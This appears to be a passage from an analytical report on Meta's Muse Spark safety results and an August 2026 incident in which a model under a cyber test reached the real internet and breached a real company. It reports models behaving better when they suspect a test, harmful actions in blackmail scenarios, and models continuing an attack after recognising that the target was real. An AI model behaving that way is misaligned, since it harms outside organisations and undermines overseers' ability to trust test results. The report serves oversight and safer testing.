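That is an impressive improvement, but the model often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Meta puts the share of such runs at about 79% in one part of its report and 75.0% in a table in another. The table also compares the two groups:

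| Did the model mention a possible test? | Runs | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,539 | 0.3% |
| No | 512 | 4.1% |

About four-fifths of the harmful actions therefore came from the quarter of runs in which the model didn't mention a test. Meta's classifier also classified the suspicion as having influenced the model's decision in 53% of all runs. An agent working at a real company has no reason to suspect a test, so 4.1% may be a better estimate for it than 1.1%.

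Meta warns that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones in which harm is least tempting. The test is also unrealistic by design, because a real agent can usually stop and tell someone about the conflict. Even so, 4.1% would be far below the first Muse Spark's 47.7%, so the improvement is probably real.

SAVE-Bench is more convincing in this respect because Muse Spark 1.1 voiced suspicion in only about 2% of runs. The benchmark's cases resemble ordinary jobs and may also be closer to how an agent is likely to cause harm in practice, by publishing the wrong file rather than blackmailing an executive.

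### Questions and confirmations in Muse Spark 1.3

Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.3 to collaborate more actively with users. According to the September announcement, the model asks clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, asks for help when it gets stuck, and confirms before taking consequential actions. Meta also says the model is better at recognising when it has hit an obstacle, a situation in which an earlier model might have invented a result. On long jobs it can give frequent updates or work silently, as the user prefers.

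These are the right things to improve, but Meta gives no figures for them in the announcement. A useful measurement would count both the questions the model should have asked but didn't and those it asked unnecessarily. Suppose answering a question takes the user two minutes, and a wrong guess takes two hours to fix. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 2 ÷ 120, or about 1.7%. It should ask before publishing the customers' addresses even if it is almost certain, because the owner can't reliably undo that. But if it also asks about every colour and font, she may start approving its requests without reading them, including the one about the addresses.

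When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, it held back the highest reasoning setting for more safety testing. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test a few weeks before the release. Wang told Axios that Meta had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety and alignment but had "not yet had to pause" any work.

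Outside tests could help check Meta's claims. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that launched in early December, has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. One benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, and another measures how often agents cheat or overstep their limits on ordinary tasks. The newest reports on its front page are for OpenAI and Google models, and the page shows no score for any version of Muse.

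## The August 2026 test in which the model entered another company's systems

On 5 August 2026, the day it released Muse Spark 1.2, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The Information had first reported the incident, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta ran the test with Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can hack. In such tests, a model plays an attacker and tries to reach a target inside a simulated network. The network should have no connection to the real internet, but in this test it did.

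### Three accounts of one breach

Meta has said very little about the incident. Willison (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a spokesperson blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the internet access. Meta also promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026). The retrospective does not appear to be public as of early December.

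Irregular first described the breach as the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026). Irregular then published a longer account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August.

| | Meta | Irregular | The Information's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model got online | Irregular misconfigured the test | Internet access was available unintentionally | An error in setting up the sandbox |
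| What it did | Exploited a vulnerability in another company | Models attacked a real site they took for the simulated target | Breached a company and changed its internal systems |
| Which model | "One of our models" | Not named | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The claim about changes to internal systems comes from one unnamed person. The Next Web repeats it as fact but gives no separate evidence. Irregular mentions access to a production database but no changes, and Meta hasn't confirmed any changes.

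Sources disagree about whether Meta identified Muse Spark 1.1 as the model involved. Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026) says Meta did. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta didn't specify the model, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the model's name as unconfirmed. The spokesperson's quoted words support SiliconANGLE's account. The identification is probably right, since none of these outlets reports a denial, but it depends on The Information's sources.

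### A fictional company with a real namesake

Irregular's scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee get at data in a medium-sized company. The engineers invented a name for the company without realising that a real website used it. The model received that name, along with the target's addresses inside the simulation. It also had internet access, so it could find the real company while looking for the fictional one.

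Irregular says the models left the simulated environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

A rare event becomes likely when testers run enough simulations. If one simulation in 20,000 goes wrong and Irregular runs 5,000 on each of four models, the chance of at least one incident is about 63%.

Irregular says its customers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, from a single scenario. If so, Meta's model probably attacked the same site as some of its rivals' models, but Irregular doesn't break down the incidents by customer or give a total.

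The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports security experts' criticism of these gaps. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular offers three explanations for the shared name: its staff made an oversight, the real site was little known, and new sites can appear after a test is designed. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last of these.

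### Setup error, model error or both

Anthropic has published much more about its own cases, which makes them the best available guide to Meta's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations after reaching the internet from Irregular's environment or while interacting with it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also attacked a real site during Irregular's tests.

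In OpenAI's earlier incident, its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests, however, the connection was already open.

Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompt wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told it was online.

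The setup error was necessary for these breaches, but it doesn't fully explain them, because the models responded differently to signs that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real system in all four of its runs, and carried on each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computer's calendar showed the year 2026.
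- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the most plausible reading of its cases is that both the testers and the models contributed to the incidents. The testers left the connection open, and at least one model continued after recognising that its target was real.

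Meta hasn't published the model's instructions or a record of the run, so there isn't enough evidence to choose between these readings in its case. If Muse Spark 1.1 never encountered a sign that the site was real, the setup error explains most of what happened. If it detected one and continued, as Opus 4.7 did, Meta also has a serious problem with the model.

Muse Spark 1.1 often suspects that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenarios, it behaved better when it said it might be in a test. The same suspicion could make it behave worse in a hacking exercise, because a model that assumes every target is staged has little reason to limit its attacks.

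### Boundaries for unattended work

An agent pursuing a goal uses whatever its environment makes available. In Anthropic's account, Claude turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. Users want an agent on a long job to try another route after hundreds of turns, as long as that route is permitted.

The same thing could happen in ordinary work. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to repair the test version of her website, and the test database is down. The agent finds the password for the live database in a settings file, connects to the live database instead, and deletes real orders while cleaning up after its tests. Telling the agent to leave the live shop alone would help, but it could still mistake one database for the other. As with the secret keys in SWE-PI, it is safer to keep the password out of the workspace.

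Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance likewise told SiliconANGLE that "instruction is not containment." But containment can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July, although its earliest incidents date from April.

Someone therefore has to check the sandbox's boundary from the inside. Before each run, a small program in the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. Repeating the check during the run would catch a connection that opened later.

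Live monitoring is another safeguard. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the AI companies took to detect the behaviour. Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because its logs are full of simulated attacks, so ordinary warning systems flag almost everything. That is a fair point about traffic inside the simulation, but much less convincing about traffic leaving a sandbox that should have no outside connection, since any such traffic signals a problem.

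The job is harder when testers want the agent to have internet access. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but didn't explain what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. Clear instructions matter most here, because the harness can't block all internet access.

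### Meta's July risk assessment

On 9 July, Meta published its assessment of the dangers Muse Spark 1.1 might pose. Under Meta's rules, a model is "high risk" if its capabilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophic outcome. Meta couldn't rule this out for cybersecurity when it tested the model without safeguards. With the safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

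The scores behind this judgement were mixed:

| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 hacking puzzles | 92.9% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in real software | 59.0% (GPT-5.5: 81.8%) |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 5 of 869 tasks in two hours |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long break-ins across several simulated machines | 1 of 200 attempts |

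Irregular developed CyScenarioBench, but neither company says whether the breach happened during that test.

The model succeeded in 0.5% of long simulated break-ins. Irregular says the real site lacked several common protections and was easy for most frontier models to exploit. A model can fail almost every difficult simulated break-in and still get into a poorly protected company, so the breach is weak evidence that Meta underestimated the model's hacking skill.

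The test reveals more about the limits of Meta's safeguards. Meta described training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding further defences around it, and looking for users who persistently try to misuse it. These measures are meant to stop malicious customers. In Irregular's test, hacking was the assigned task, and testers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. Meta's own capability tests used a version without refusal training, but Meta hasn't said which version Irregular used.

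The breach shows that a model can cause harm in testing, before the safeguards for customers apply. It doesn't contradict Meta's rating for the product that customers use. Meta also rated the risk of losing control of Muse Spark 1.1 as moderate or lower, partly because of the model's propensities. But the breach may have required only an assigned goal and an open connection, not an unusual propensity.

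Irregular says it tests models before release, so the breach may have happened before 9 July. If so, Meta may have published its assessment without knowing that the model had already entered a real company's systems. Meta hasn't given the date of the test or said when it learned of the breach.

### Questions from Congress

On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg a letter asking for information that would settle much of this. She requested a timeline with exact times, the model's full instructions, complete transcripts and an explanation of how Meta decides to run models with fewer safeguards. She also asked whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access before. She asked for an answer by 7 September, but no reply appears to be public.

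The letter refers to the models' "successful efforts" to get online. That fits the Hugging Face incident, but in Irregular's tests the models didn't have to break out. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped there if someone had still left it connected to the internet.

Three days later, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the same series of incidents. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released its logs.

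### Changes to testing

Irregular disabled the scenario, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and promised a white paper on running tests safely. OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and when a test should stop.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as the first phase of the work. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

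In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. It advises testers to state the scope of each task clearly, limit network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. It also advises them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

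The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits of its task. Their examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. Irregular's mistake therefore wouldn't by itself stop the breach from counting as a control incident under that definition.

The agencies also recommend notifying the government. Blunt Rochester had asked in August whether Meta informed any federal agency of the breach, and Meta hasn't said publicly whether it did.
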